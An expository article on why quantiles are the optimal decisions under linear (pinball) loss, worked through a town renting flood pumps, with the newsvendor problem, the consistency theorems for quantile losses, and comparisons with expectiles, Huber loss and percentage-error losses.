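# Quantiles as optimal decisions under linear loss, and how they behave when the variable is transformed

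## What are a predictive distribution, a quantile and a linear loss?

A quantile is a value that an uncertain quantity stays at or below with a chosen probability. The median is the quantile at probability 0.5, and the 90th percentile of a river's peak flow is the quantile at 0.9. Quantiles matter for decisions because people in many trades must commit to a number before they know the outcome, and they lose one amount for each unit the number is too low and another for each unit it is too high. The best number to commit to is then a quantile, and its level depends only on those two rates. If an increasing function converts the quantity to another scale, such as river flow to water depth, the quantile converts the same way and keeps its level, with some qualifications for functions that jump.

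Francis Edgeworth worked on a version of this problem in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should keep against random withdrawals. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) cites 1960s textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Ferguson for the general result. Gneiting also notes that people in finance often call a quantile "value-at-risk".

### Predictive distributions

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible values of a future quantity Y. It is usually written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the probability that Y is at most y. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that tomorrow's high will be 25 degrees or less, then F(25) = 0.7, and the probability of a higher temperature is 1 − F(25) = 0.3. As y increases, F(y) rises from 0 towards 1 and never decreases.

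F need not rise smoothly. If a single value has positive probability, F jumps at that value by that probability. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, allow for jumps because rain, streamflow and wind are typically part discrete and part continuous. If the chance of a dry day is 60%, for example, F for rainfall jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero millimetres and rises gradually from there. F can also be flat over a range of values, which means the forecaster gives that range no probability.

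A predictive distribution can come from a formula or from simulation. In February 1996 the Bank of England began to issue quarterly inflation forecasts as full distributions, using a formula that joins halves of two normal curves with different widths. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) uses simulations from the German Weather Service's regional ensemble, a set of 20 runs of one weather model with varied starting conditions, boundary conditions and physics. If each run has equal weight, F is a step function with 20 steps, each 0.05 high. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk and epidemics among the fields where predictive distributions are now routine.

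People often reduce a predictive distribution to one number because a decision requires it. A town has to choose how many pumps to rent, and a wind farm that sells its power ahead of time has to offer a definite quantity. If the wind then blows harder than forecast, the farm sells the surplus at a loss, and if the wind drops, it buys the missing power on the spot market. Gneiting thinks that forecasts should be probabilistic, but he accepts that decisions, market rules, reporting requirements and habit keep single numbers in demand. His lecture slides, *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, begin with a statistician who has worked hard to produce a full distribution and only then finds out that the client needs one figure.

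### Quantiles, including the awkward cases

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, the quantile at level α is the single value x at which F(x) = α, so the outcome exceeds it with probability 1 − α. On a graph of F, the quantile is the point on the horizontal axis directly below where the curve reaches height α. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary probability forecast, where the user picks a threshold, such as 50 millimetres of rain, and reads off the chance of reaching it. With a quantile, the user picks the probability first and reads off a value in millimetres.

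Jumps and flat stretches spoil the recipe, since the horizontal line at height α may miss the curve altogether or may run along it. The general definition copes with both. A quantile at level α, for α strictly between 0 and 1, is any x for which

P(Y < x) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ x).

In words, the probability strictly below x is no more than α, and the probability at or below x is no less. Suppose that Y is the number of days next week on which a low-lying road floods, with these probabilities:

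| Flooded days y | Probability of y | F(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No value has F(y) = 0.7, because F jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 at one day. The 0.7 quantile is still 1, because 1 is the only value that satisfies the definition. The probability below it is 0.5, and the probability at or below it is 0.8. For the same reason, 1 is the quantile for every other level strictly between 0.5 and 0.8. The everyday wording ("stays at or below it with probability α") is slightly false at level 0.7, since the road floods on at most one day with probability 0.8.

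At level 0.8 the problem is the opposite, because more than one value qualifies. F equals 0.8 from 1 up to 2, so the quantile is the whole interval from 1 to 2, including both endpoints. The interval contains values such as 1.6, which is not a possible number of days.

Choosing a single value requires a convention. Taggart and Loveday take the smallest value at which F reaches α, here 1. Hosseini (2010), in *Quantiles Equivariance*, keeps both ends of the interval and calls them the left and right quantiles, here 1 and 2. He also notes that the outcome has zero probability of falling strictly between them, however far apart they are.

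This ambiguity matters in practice. If the 20 runs of an ensemble all differ and are sorted from lowest to highest, F reaches exactly 0.9 at the eighteenth run and stays there until the nineteenth, so any number from the eighteenth to the nineteenth is a quantile at level 0.9. For an extreme event, those two runs can lie far apart. Different software may then return different but equally valid "90th percentiles" from the same 20 runs.

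### Loss and the optimal decision

A quantile describes a feature of a distribution. Choosing a decision also requires a loss function L(x, y), which gives the loss, in money or in some wider social measure, from choosing x when the outcome is y. The decision maker doesn't know y when choosing x, so they calculate the expected loss of x by averaging the loss over the predictive distribution, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The optimal decision, also called the Bayes act, is the x with the lowest expected loss.

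The flooded road can serve again. Suppose that a council must announce a number of days, and that its loss is the absolute error, meaning the distance between the announcement and the truth. Announcing 2 gives an expected loss of

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.4.

Announcing 1 lowers this to 0.8. Announcing 0, or anything between 0 and 1, also gives 0.8, so all of these numbers are optimal, and they are exactly the medians of the distribution. If the council's beliefs about the road stay the same but the loss is the squared error, the best announcement is the mean, 0.8 days. Its expected loss is 0.96, compared with 1.0 for announcing 1 and 1.6 for announcing 0.

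A request for a "best guess" therefore has no definite answer until somebody specifies the loss or names the summary they want. Gneiting uses a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value to show what can go wrong otherwise. His "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean each day, while his "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician's distribution was correct, but the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median, which here is a bit under half the mean, has a mean absolute error of 0.86.

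Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which decision is optimal, so the currency does not matter. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome y does not change it either, because the term adds the same amount to the loss of every decision. Both facts simplify later calculations. An optimal decision need not exist, and it need not be unique, as the medians of the road example show. Gneiting notes that one does exist in most cases of practical interest.

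### Linear loss

Linear loss charges a fixed rate for each unit of error, with one rate for each direction. Write c_u for the cost of a unit of shortfall, when the decision is under the outcome, and c_o for the cost of a unit of excess, when it is over. Then

L(x, y) = c_u × (y − x) if y is at least x,

L(x, y) = c_o × (x − y) if y is less than x.

For a fixed outcome, the graph of the loss against the decision is a V with straight arms. Its point lies on the horizontal axis, where the decision equals the outcome. The loss rises by c_u per unit of shortfall, to the left of the point, and by c_o per unit of excess, to the right. The left arm is steeper if c_u is greater than c_o. When both rates are 1, the V is symmetrical and the loss is the absolute error.

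The key assumption is that both arms of the loss function are straight, so the hundredth unit of shortfall adds exactly as much loss as the first. Many real losses are not linear. For example, a dyke holds back the water until it fails, and the loss then jumps. Whether straight arms are a fair description therefore depends on the application.

This loss is also called pinball, tick, hinge or "linlin" loss, and statisticians who fit quantiles to data call it the check function. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the best decision, so only the ratio of the two rates matters, and rates of 9 and 1 lead to the same choice as rates of 900 and 100. The expected loss is finite as long as Y has a finite mean, which rules out only distributions with very heavy tails. It is a standard result that a quantile minimises the expected loss, and Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal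 point forecasts*, relates the level of that quantile to the different losses from predicting too little and too much.

### A town renting pumps

Suppose a town expects a flood and has to rent pumping capacity before the water arrives. The town measures capacity in the same units as the flood's peak flow. Each unit of capacity costs 1 to rent, whether or not it is needed, and each unit of peak flow beyond the rented capacity causes 10 in damage.

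If the town rents 120 units and the peak is 150, it pays 120 in rent and suffers 300 in damage, a total of 420. With perfect foresight it would have rented 150 units and paid 150, so the mistake cost 270, or 9 for each of the 30 missing units. If the peak is 90, the town pays 120 when 90 would have been enough, so the mistake costs 30, or 1 for each unused unit. The loss is therefore linear, with c_u = 9 and c_o = 1. Measuring against perfect foresight doesn't change which decision is best, because the perfect-foresight bill depends only on the flood, not on how much the town rents. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues model protection against weather in the same way. If each unit of protection costs C and each unit left unprotected loses L, then each excess unit costs C and each missing unit costs L − C.

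The town's forecaster gives the peak flow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the flow follows a normal curve. Its median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The cumulative function is

F(y) = Φ((ln y − ln 100) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution. This F has no jumps and no flat stretches at positive flows, so each level has exactly one quantile. The peak lies between about 61 and 165 with probability 68%. It exceeds 150 with a probability of about 21%, and 200 with a probability of about 8%.

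The distribution is skewed to the right. A flood can be hundreds of units above the median but never more than 100 below it, and the rare large floods pull the mean up to 100 × exp(0.5²/2) = 113.3. The density peaks at about 78, the most likely single value. A forecaster could defend the median, the mean or the peak as a one-number summary of the flood, but none of them depends on what a missing pump costs the town. If the town rents 113.3 units of capacity, the flood still has a 40% chance of exceeding it, and each unit of shortfall costs the town 9.

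## Why does linear loss make a quantile the best decision?

Suppose the town has rented 113.3 units of pumping capacity, the mean of its forecast, and considers renting one more. There is a 40% chance that the flood exceeds 113.3 and the extra unit avoids a loss of 9. In the other 60% of cases, the town wastes the unit's rent of 1. The average gain is 0.40 × 9 − 0.60 × 1 = 3.0, so 113.3 units are too few. At 150 units, adding another still gains about 1.1 on average. At 200, it loses about 0.2 on average, because the chance of needing it has fallen to 8%. The best number is therefore between 150 and 200.

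### The marginal argument

The same reasoning works for any linear loss. Let the decision stand at x, and consider raising it slightly. If the outcome is higher than x, each added unit saves c_u. If it is not, each added unit costs c_o. The expected saving per added unit is therefore

c_u × (1 − F(x)) − c_o × F(x).

F never decreases, so this saving can only shrink or stay level as x grows. The decision maker should go on adding while it is positive and stop when it reaches zero, which happens where

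F(x) = c_u / (c_u + c_o) = α.

The best x is thus the quantile at level α. Inventory theorists call α the critical ratio, or critical fractile. The costs alone determine α, and the predictive distribution then determines the corresponding amount. At the best x, the odds that the amount is enough are c_u to c_o. For the town these odds are 9 to 1, so it should rent enough capacity to have a 90% chance of coping.

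The optimal level can be below one half. Course slides from Georgia Tech give the example of a newspaper seller who pays 70 cents for a paper, sells it for a dollar and recovers 20 cents on an unsold copy. Each missed sale costs the seller 30 cents of profit and each leftover copy costs 50 cents, so the level is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The seller should therefore stock less than the median demand and expect to run out on most days.

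### A proof that covers jumps and flat stretches

The marginal argument treats the extra amount as so small that the outcome almost never falls within it. This works when F is smooth. If F jumps, there may be no x at which F(x) = α, in which case the rule of stopping there fails. Looking separately at the slope of the expected loss on each side of x solves this problem.

Fix an outcome y first. The loss as a function of x is a V with its point at y. Just to the right of x, the slope is c_o if y is at or below x, and −c_u if y is above x. Averaging over the predictive distribution gives the right-hand slope of the expected loss:

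c_o × P(Y ≤ x) − c_u × P(Y > x) = (c_u + c_o) × (P(Y ≤ x) − α).

Just to the left of x, an outcome exactly equal to x counts with the higher ones, because lowering the decision would leave it uncovered. The left-hand slope is therefore

(c_u + c_o) × (P(Y < x) − α).

(Averaging the slopes is legitimate because every one of them lies between −c_u and c_o.)

Each V is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as x increases, and an average of convex curves is convex too. A convex curve is at its lowest exactly where the slope on the left is zero or negative and the slope on the right is zero or positive. Here that means

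P(Y < x) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ x),

which is the general definition of a quantile at level α, word for word. So every quantile at that level is optimal, and nothing else is. The proof never mentions a density.

The flooded road shows both awkward cases. Suppose the council loses 7 for each day it announces too few and 3 for each day too many, so that α = 0.7. At one day, the slope of the expected loss is 10 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −2 on the left and 10 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1 on the right, so the expected loss has a corner and reaches its minimum there. That minimum is 3.6, compared with 5.6 for announcing no days and 4.6 for two. If the rates are 4 and 1 instead, α is 0.8 and the slope between one day and two is zero. Every announcement in that interval has an expected loss of 1.7, so the council may pick any of them.

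For quantities that come only in whole units, the marginal argument is exact as it stands. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, compare an order of Q items with an order of Q + 1. The extra item is useful only if demand exceeds Q, so it changes the expected cost by

c_o − (c_u + c_o) × P(Y > Q).

This difference never decreases as Q grows, and it approaches c_o, which is positive. The best order is therefore the first Q at which the difference is zero or positive, which is the smallest whole number at which F is at least α.

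### The price of a wrong choice

The slopes also give the cost of missing the best decision. Let q be a quantile at level α and let x be some other decision. The change in expected loss from q to x is the accumulated slope along the way:

excess expected loss at x = (c_u + c_o) × ∫ from q to x of (F(t) − α) dt.

On a graph, this excess is the area between F and a horizontal line at height α, from q to x, multiplied by c_u + c_o. It cannot be negative, because F is at least α between q and x when x is above q. When x is below q, F is at most α between them, but the integral runs from right to left, which reverses the sign. This gives a second proof that q is optimal. The formula holds for any F, because a jump in F adds no area.

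This result holds even when Y has no finite mean. The expected loss of each decision is then infinite, but the difference in loss between two decisions never exceeds the distance between them times the larger loss rate. The average difference is therefore finite, and the two decisions can still be ranked. Gneiting describes the same method for the median, where subtracting a term that depends only on the outcome from the loss removes the need for any condition on the mean.

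If F has a density f that is continuous near q, the excess for a small miss is approximately

½ × (c_u + c_o) × f(q) × (x − q)².

Halving a small error cuts the expected loss it adds to about a quarter. Far from q, each further unit of error adds almost c_o on the high side, where F is close to 1, and almost c_u on the low side, where F is close to 0.

### The loss that remains

Even the best decision leaves some expected loss, since the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose F is continuous. Let b be the mean of the outcomes below q and a the mean of those above it. The outcome falls below q with probability α, and the average excess is then q − b. It falls above q with probability 1 − α, and the average shortfall is then a − q. The expected loss is

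c_o × α × (q − b) + c_u × (1 − α) × (a − q).

Since c_u = α(c_u + c_o) and c_o = (1 − α)(c_u + c_o), both terms contain the factor (c_u + c_o)α(1 − α). Taking it out leaves (q − b) + (a − q), and q cancels:

minimum expected loss = (c_u + c_o) × α(1 − α) × (a − b).

What remains depends on how far apart the two groups of outcomes lie on average, and this gap is where a sharper forecast pays. (If F jumps at q, the formula still works once the probability at q is split between the two groups so that the lower one has weight exactly α.)

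The overall mean m equals αb + (1 − α)a, so the minimum simplifies to c_o × (a − m).

### How many pumps should the town rent?

For the town, α = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The standard normal distribution has its 0.9 quantile at 1.2816, so the best capacity is

100 × exp(0.5 × 1.2816) = 189.8 units.

Floods above 189.8 average 246.2, and those below it average 98.6. The minimum expected loss is therefore 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (246.2 − 98.6), or about 133. The shorter formula, 1 × (246.2 − 113.3), gives the same result, where 113.3 is the mean of all floods.

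With perfect foresight, the town would pay 113 on average. The expected loss of 133 adds to this, so the town's expected bill for rent and damage is 113 + 133 = 246. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth at most 133 to the town.

| Capacity rented | Probability that the flood exceeds it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 77.9 (most likely value) | 69% | 379 |
| 100 (median) | 50% | 270 |
| 113.3 (mean) | 40% | 224 |
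| 189.8 (0.9 quantile) | 10% | 133 |
| 250 | 3% | 157 |

Renting the mean costs the town 91 more than necessary, and renting the median costs it 137 more. People seem to choose amounts near the mean anyway. In Schweitzer and Cachon's newsvendor experiments, published in 2000, participants were told the demand distribution but still tended to order too close to expected demand.

The expected loss curve is quite flat near the best choice. Renting 170 pumps raises the expected loss by about 4, and renting 210 raises it by about 3, so the town gains little by getting the number exactly right. Larger errors matter more, especially shortages. Renting 100 pumps too few raises the expected loss by 182, compared with 54 for renting 100 too many.

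The costs are often harder to determine than the forecast, so the next table shows how the best decision changes with the damage from each missing unit when the rent stays at 1. The shortfall rate c_u is that damage minus the rent the town saved.

| Damage per missing unit | c_u | Level α | Best capacity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 43 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 140.1 | 82 |
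| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 189.8 | 133 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 227.6 | 173 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 320.0 | 271 |

When the damage rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, the best capacity rises by only 69%. The increase depends on the upper tail of the forecast and would be larger if that tail were heavier. The mean is the right choice only if the damage is about 2.5 per missing unit, a figure with no special significance for the town. If damage is no greater than rent, the town should rent nothing.

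A mistake about the costs may raise the expected loss only slightly. Suppose the town believes that each missing unit does 20 in damage, when the true figure is 10, and so rents 227.6 units. Its expected loss under the true costs is about 143, or 8% above the minimum.

### From bank reserves to newspapers

The earliest known version of the problem is how much cash a bank should hold in reserve. Idle cash earns nothing, but a bank that runs short when depositors want their money is in serious trouble. Edgeworth studied this problem in *The mathematical theory of banking*, which he read to the British Association in September 1886 and published in March 1888. He used the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent withdrawals approximately follows a normal curve.

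For n similar depositors, the mean of that curve is proportional to n, but its standard deviation is proportional only to the square root of n. A quantile of total withdrawals is therefore the mean plus a cushion proportional to the square root of n. A bank with a hundred times as many depositors needs only ten times the cushion. Later economists used this to argue that large banks have an advantage in holding reserves.

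In the newsvendor problem, a seller must decide in the morning how many newspapers to stock and cannot order more later, and by evening the unsold copies are worth little or nothing. *Operational Research* (2023) traces the problem to Edgeworth's bank and its general formulation to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951). That paper has no newspaper seller in it. Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote it for businesses and for bodies such as hospitals and government agencies, which have to put a value on doing their job. A "newsboy" appears in a 1951 book by Morse and Kimball, and the gender-neutral "newsvendor" came later.

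Their one-period model includes a purchase price, a storage cost, a value for each unit delivered and a penalty for running out. They remark that the penalty can be very high, and quote Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse. If bulk orders bring no discount and the penalty is proportional to the shortage, their condition for the best stock says that the probability of running out should equal

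(price + storage cost per unit) / (value of a delivered unit + penalty per missing unit).

This ratio is another way of writing 1 − α. For the town, it is the rent of 1 divided by the damage of 10, so the probability of running out is 10%.

Arrow and colleagues observed that some earlier writers had picked an acceptable probability of running out. They argued that such a choice always implies a judgement about how bad a shortage is, and that their formula makes this judgement explicit. The formula can also be used in reverse to find what costs would justify a given stock level, which is a useful check when people can estimate costs only roughly. Under normal demand, a manager who holds two standard deviations more than average demand accepts a 2.3% chance of running out. In their model, this makes sense if the value and penalty attached to a missing unit come to 44 times the cost of stocking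 one. With three standard deviations, the multiple is 740, and a manager who finds that absurdly high can conclude that the stock is too large.

The textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967) stated the result without tying it to inventories. Gneiting points out that quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, is based on the same property. Their method fits a line or curve to data by minimising the total linear loss instead of the total squared error, so the fitted curve estimates a quantile instead of a mean. In quantile regression, the loss is usually divided by c_u + c_o, so that a unit of shortfall adds α to the loss, a unit of excess adds 1 − α, and only the level α remains to be chosen.

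The formula also applies to some repeated decisions. A shop that reorders regularly, at no fixed cost per order, should top up its stock to a set level each time. If demand has the same distribution in every period, *Operational Research* gives that level by the newsvendor formula. The cost of excess is then the cost of storage, the cost of shortfall is the cost of delayed orders, and the uncertain quantity is demand over the delivery time. A fixed charge per order changes the policy, because it is then cheaper to wait until stock is low and order a large batch. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) starts from the one-period result. It takes as well known that the best order is the critical quantile of demand given the available information, and deals with how to estimate that quantile from records.

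### What the proof assumes

Both rates must be constant, because the proof relies on the loss having the same slope, −c_u, for every outcome above x. The result no longer holds if the penalty is a lump sum. Arrow and colleagues consider a case in which running out costs a fixed amount A, whatever the size of the shortage, and stock costs k per unit. An extra unit then helps only if it is exactly enough to prevent a shortage, so the best stock satisfies f(x) = k/A, where f is the density of demand. The probability of running out then depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on the costs. Some other losses give the same quantile as linear loss, but only if they curve in a particular way.

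This result assumes that the aim is to minimise expected loss. That aim suits a decision maker who faces many similar choices, or one for whom any single loss is small. A town that one flood could bankrupt may reasonably want more pumps than the formula recommends. The town can still minimise expected loss if it measures loss in utility instead of money, but the loss may no longer be linear. Some other aims need less information. Rossi and colleagues describe Scarf's 1958 work on a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand and chooses the order quantity that maximises worst-case expected profit.

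Finally, the decision must not affect the outcome, because the proof keeps F fixed as x changes. Arrow and colleagues ensure this by ruling out advertising and changes in the selling price, but they also describe a shop where the assumption fails. Customers who find the shelf empty do not come back, so low stock today reduces demand tomorrow. The town would have a similar problem if its pumps emptied into the river upstream of the gauge, because renting more pumps would raise the peak it is preparing for.

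## Which other losses lead to the same quantile?

A wind farm that sells its power ahead of time loses one fixed amount on each surplus unit it sells and another on each missing unit it buys. Its loss is therefore linear in power, but not in wind speed. Turbine output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed and then levels off, at 20 metres per second in an example from Gneiting's slides. If the farm forecasts 10 metres per second and the wind blows at 12, the cubes differ by 728. If it forecasts 18 and the wind blows at 20, they differ by 2,168. An error of the same size above 20 costs nothing. The best forecast is still a quantile of the wind speed, and its level still depends only on the two losses per unit.

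Losses of this kind are called generalised piecewise linear. Let g be any nondecreasing function, and scale the two rates so that they add up to one. Then

L(x, y) = α × (g(y) − g(x)) if y is at least x,

L(x, y) = (1 − α) × (g(x) − g(y)) if y is less than x.

These losses are usually written compactly as (1(x ≥ y) − α)(g(x) − g(y)), where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. Linear loss is the case g(y) = y.

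A loss is consistent for a summary, such as the mean or a quantile, if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected loss for every predictive distribution confined to a bounded range. Gneiting combines results proved by Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 into one theorem, under which a loss is consistent for the α-quantile exactly when it has the form above. The theorem applies to losses that are never negative, are zero for a perfect forecast, change continuously with x, and have a continuous slope in x except where x = y.

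The marginal argument explains why g does not change the optimal decision. If the decision is x, a small increase raises the loss by (1 − α)g′(x) per unit when the outcome is lower and reduces it by αg′(x) per unit when the outcome is higher. The slope g′(x) may be much larger at some levels than at others, but it multiplies both amounts equally, so the expected increase and reduction in loss still balance at the same x.

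### Why these losses all pick the quantile

The full proof needs neither a slope for g nor a density for Y. Let q be an α-quantile and let x be a higher decision. Compare the two for each possible outcome y:

- If y is at or below q, then x loses more than q does, by (1 − α)(g(x) − g(q)).
- If y is above x, then x loses less, by α(g(x) − g(q)).
- If y is above q but not above x, the loss at x minus the loss at q is (1 − α)(g(x) − g(y)) − α(g(y) − g(q)). This shrinks as g(y) grows, and g(y) is at most g(x), so the difference is at least −α(g(x) − g(q)).

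For outcomes above q, then, x never saves more than α(g(x) − g(q)). Averaging over the distribution gives

expected loss at x − expected loss at q ≥ (g(x) − g(q)) × (P(Y ≤ q) − α).

Neither factor is negative. If x is lower than q, the same comparison gives

expected loss at x − expected loss at q ≥ (g(q) − g(x)) × (α − P(Y < q)),

and again neither factor is negative. No decision beats q, and the proof has used each half of the quantile's definition once.

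This shows that a quantile minimises expected loss, but other decisions can tie with it if g is flat somewhere. When the wind farm's quantile is 23 metres per second, every forecast from 20 upwards has the same expected loss, so a forecaster paid according to that loss has no reason to report 23 rather than another value in that range. If g is strictly increasing and g(Y) has a finite mean, every decision that is not an α-quantile has a higher expected loss, which makes the loss strictly consistent.

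A summary is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. Quantiles are elicitable whatever the tails of the distribution, since a bounded, strictly increasing g keeps every expected loss finite. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, is not elicitable. Two distributions show this when expected shortfall is taken over the worst 10% of cases. The first gives 0 with probability 0.9, and 10 and 30 with probability 0.05 each. The second gives 15 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Both have an expected shortfall of 20. If a strictly consistent loss existed, reporting 20 would minimise its expected value under each distribution, and therefore also under an equal mixture of the two. But the mixture's expected shortfall is 21.25. Gneiting uses a general version of this example and suggests that the lack of elicitability may partly explain why so little had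 been written about evaluating forecasts of expected shortfall.

### Why no other loss does

The converse rests on an idea from Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. Choose two outcomes a and b, with a below b, and let Y equal a with probability α and b with probability 1 − α. F is then flat at height α between them, so every x from a to b is an α-quantile. If a loss S is consistent for the quantile, all of these decisions must share the lowest expected loss. Its slope between a and b is therefore zero:

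α × S′(x, a) + (1 − α) × S′(x, b) = 0,

where S′ is the slope of the loss in x. Rearranging gives

S′(x, a) / (1 − α) = −S′(x, b) / α.

The left side does not involve b and the right side does not involve a, so both must equal some function h(x) of the decision alone. The slope of the loss is (1 − α)h(x) when the outcome is below x, and −αh(x) when it is above. Integrating the slope from y, where the loss is zero, to x gives the generalised piecewise linear form, with g a function whose slope is h. Since the loss is never negative, g cannot decrease.

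Gneiting calls the general method Osband's principle. It starts from an expression whose average is zero exactly when x is the requested summary. For a quantile that expression is 1(x ≥ y) − α, and for the mean it is x − y. The slope of a consistent loss must be this expression multiplied by a function of x. For the mean, the result is the class that Savage described in 1971,

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

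where φ is convex. These are the Bregman losses, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

Linear loss is therefore the only loss in the quantile's class, up to a constant multiple, that depends only on the error x − y. For any other loss that depends only on the error, the optimal decision will differ from the α-quantile for some predictive distribution, though it may equal the α-quantile for others. For example, the median minimizes expected squared error whenever the distribution is symmetric.

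### The same decision at different prices

The case g = ln applies when the decision and the outcome are both positive. With the town's rates of 9 and 1, the loss is 9 × ln(y/x) for a shortfall and ln(x/y) for an excess. The loss depends only on the ratio of y to x, so renting 50 units for a flood of 100 gives the same loss as renting 100 for a flood of 200, and changing from cubic metres to litres does not affect it.

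The 0.9 quantile of the logarithm of the town's peak flow is ln 100 + 0.5 × 1.2816 = 5.246. Exponentiating this gives 189.8 units, the same capacity as under linear loss.

Linear and logarithmic loss have the same best decision, but they can rank other decisions differently. Suppose the town can choose only between 130 units and 290. Under linear loss 130 is better, with an expected loss of 182 against 187. Under logarithmic loss 290 is better, with 1.09 against 1.21. In units, 290 is much further from the optimum than 130 is, and this outweighs the higher rate for shortfalls. In ratios the two distances are nearly equal, so the higher rate for shortfalls makes 130 the worse choice.

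The same reversal can happen when someone compares two forecasters. *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions* (Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz, 2019) cites work by Andrew Patton on when it cannot. Consistent losses are sure to agree on the ranking if both forecasts come from correct models with negligible estimation error and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Real forecasts seldom meet all of these conditions, so anyone using a consistent loss to compare them still has to choose g. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) offers a partial way around this choice by checking whether one forecast is at least as good as another under every consistent loss. The check works because each such loss is a mixture of simple threshold losses.

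### Losses that pick something else

If the loss on each side grows with the square of the error, and the two sides have weights τ and 1 − τ, the optimal decision is an expectile. It is the x at which

τ × (average shortfall) = (1 − τ) × (average excess),

where both averages run over all outcomes and count zero when there is no shortfall or no excess. A quantile balances probabilities, whereas an expectile balances distances, so it depends on how far the extreme outcomes lie from x. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean.

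Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a chosen size a and linear beyond it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperature forecasts. The Bureau had never told its forecasters which summary to report. Staff believed that the public would forgive errors of about 1°C but not errors of 4 or 5°C, and that an error of 9°C did hardly more damage to the Bureau's reputation than one of 8°C. They therefore preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Mean absolute error gives the preferred forecasts a worse score in the first comparison (1 against 0.8), and mean squared error does so in the second (40.5 against 40). Huber loss with a = 3 gives them the better score in both.

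With unequal weights on the two sides, the optimal decision under Huber loss approaches the quantile as the parameter a shrinks to zero and the expectile as a grows. Taggart calls this decision an intermediary between the two, but its value need not lie between theirs, as in the town's forecast below.

Absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, is common in business. In one 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used it and 9% used squared error. Multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome is equivalent to multiplying the density by that weight. Absolute percentage error is absolute error with weight 1/y, so the optimal decision is the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. This weighting lowers the forecast, because a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Relative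 error, |x − y|/x, raises the forecast, since its optimal decision is the median after weighting the density by y.

All of these losses can be applied to the town's flood forecast:

| Loss | Optimal decision | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | median after weighting by 1/y | 77.9 |
| Absolute error | median | 100 |
| Squared error | mean | 113.3 |
| Relative error | median after weighting by y | 128.4 |
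| Huber loss, weights 9 to 1, a = 80 | Huber functional | 170 |
| Squared error, weights 9 to 1 | 0.9 expectile | 173.6 |
| Linear or logarithmic loss, rates 9 to 1 | 0.9 quantile | 189.8 |

The last three losses all weight a shortfall nine times as heavily as an excess, but a town that minimised the squared version would run short with probability 13% instead of 10%. The ratio of the two penalties determines a quantile level only if both penalties are linear on a common scale.

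### When the better forecaster scores worse

The simulation with the statistician and the pessimist is a case of a mismatch between the loss and the reported summary. In it, Gneiting generates each day's asset value by squaring a normal variable with mean zero. That variable's variance changes from day to day, and depends on the previous day's variance and value. The variance is also the mean of the asset value, so it is what the statistician forecasts. There are two more forecasters. An optimist always forecasts 5, and "Mr. Bayes" knows what the statistician knows but also learns the loss in advance and reports the optimal decision for it. These are the average scores, with percentage error written as a fraction:

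| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both constant forecasts only on squared error. The squared normal variable is so skewed that it falls below its mean 68% of the time, so the mean is a poor substitute for the median. Forecasting the mean gives an expected absolute error of 0.97 times the mean. Forecasting zero every day gives exactly 1.00 times the mean, because the error is then the outcome itself. On absolute error, knowing the variance therefore barely helps a forecaster who reports the mean, but it helps considerably if the forecaster reports the median, as Mr. Bayes does here.

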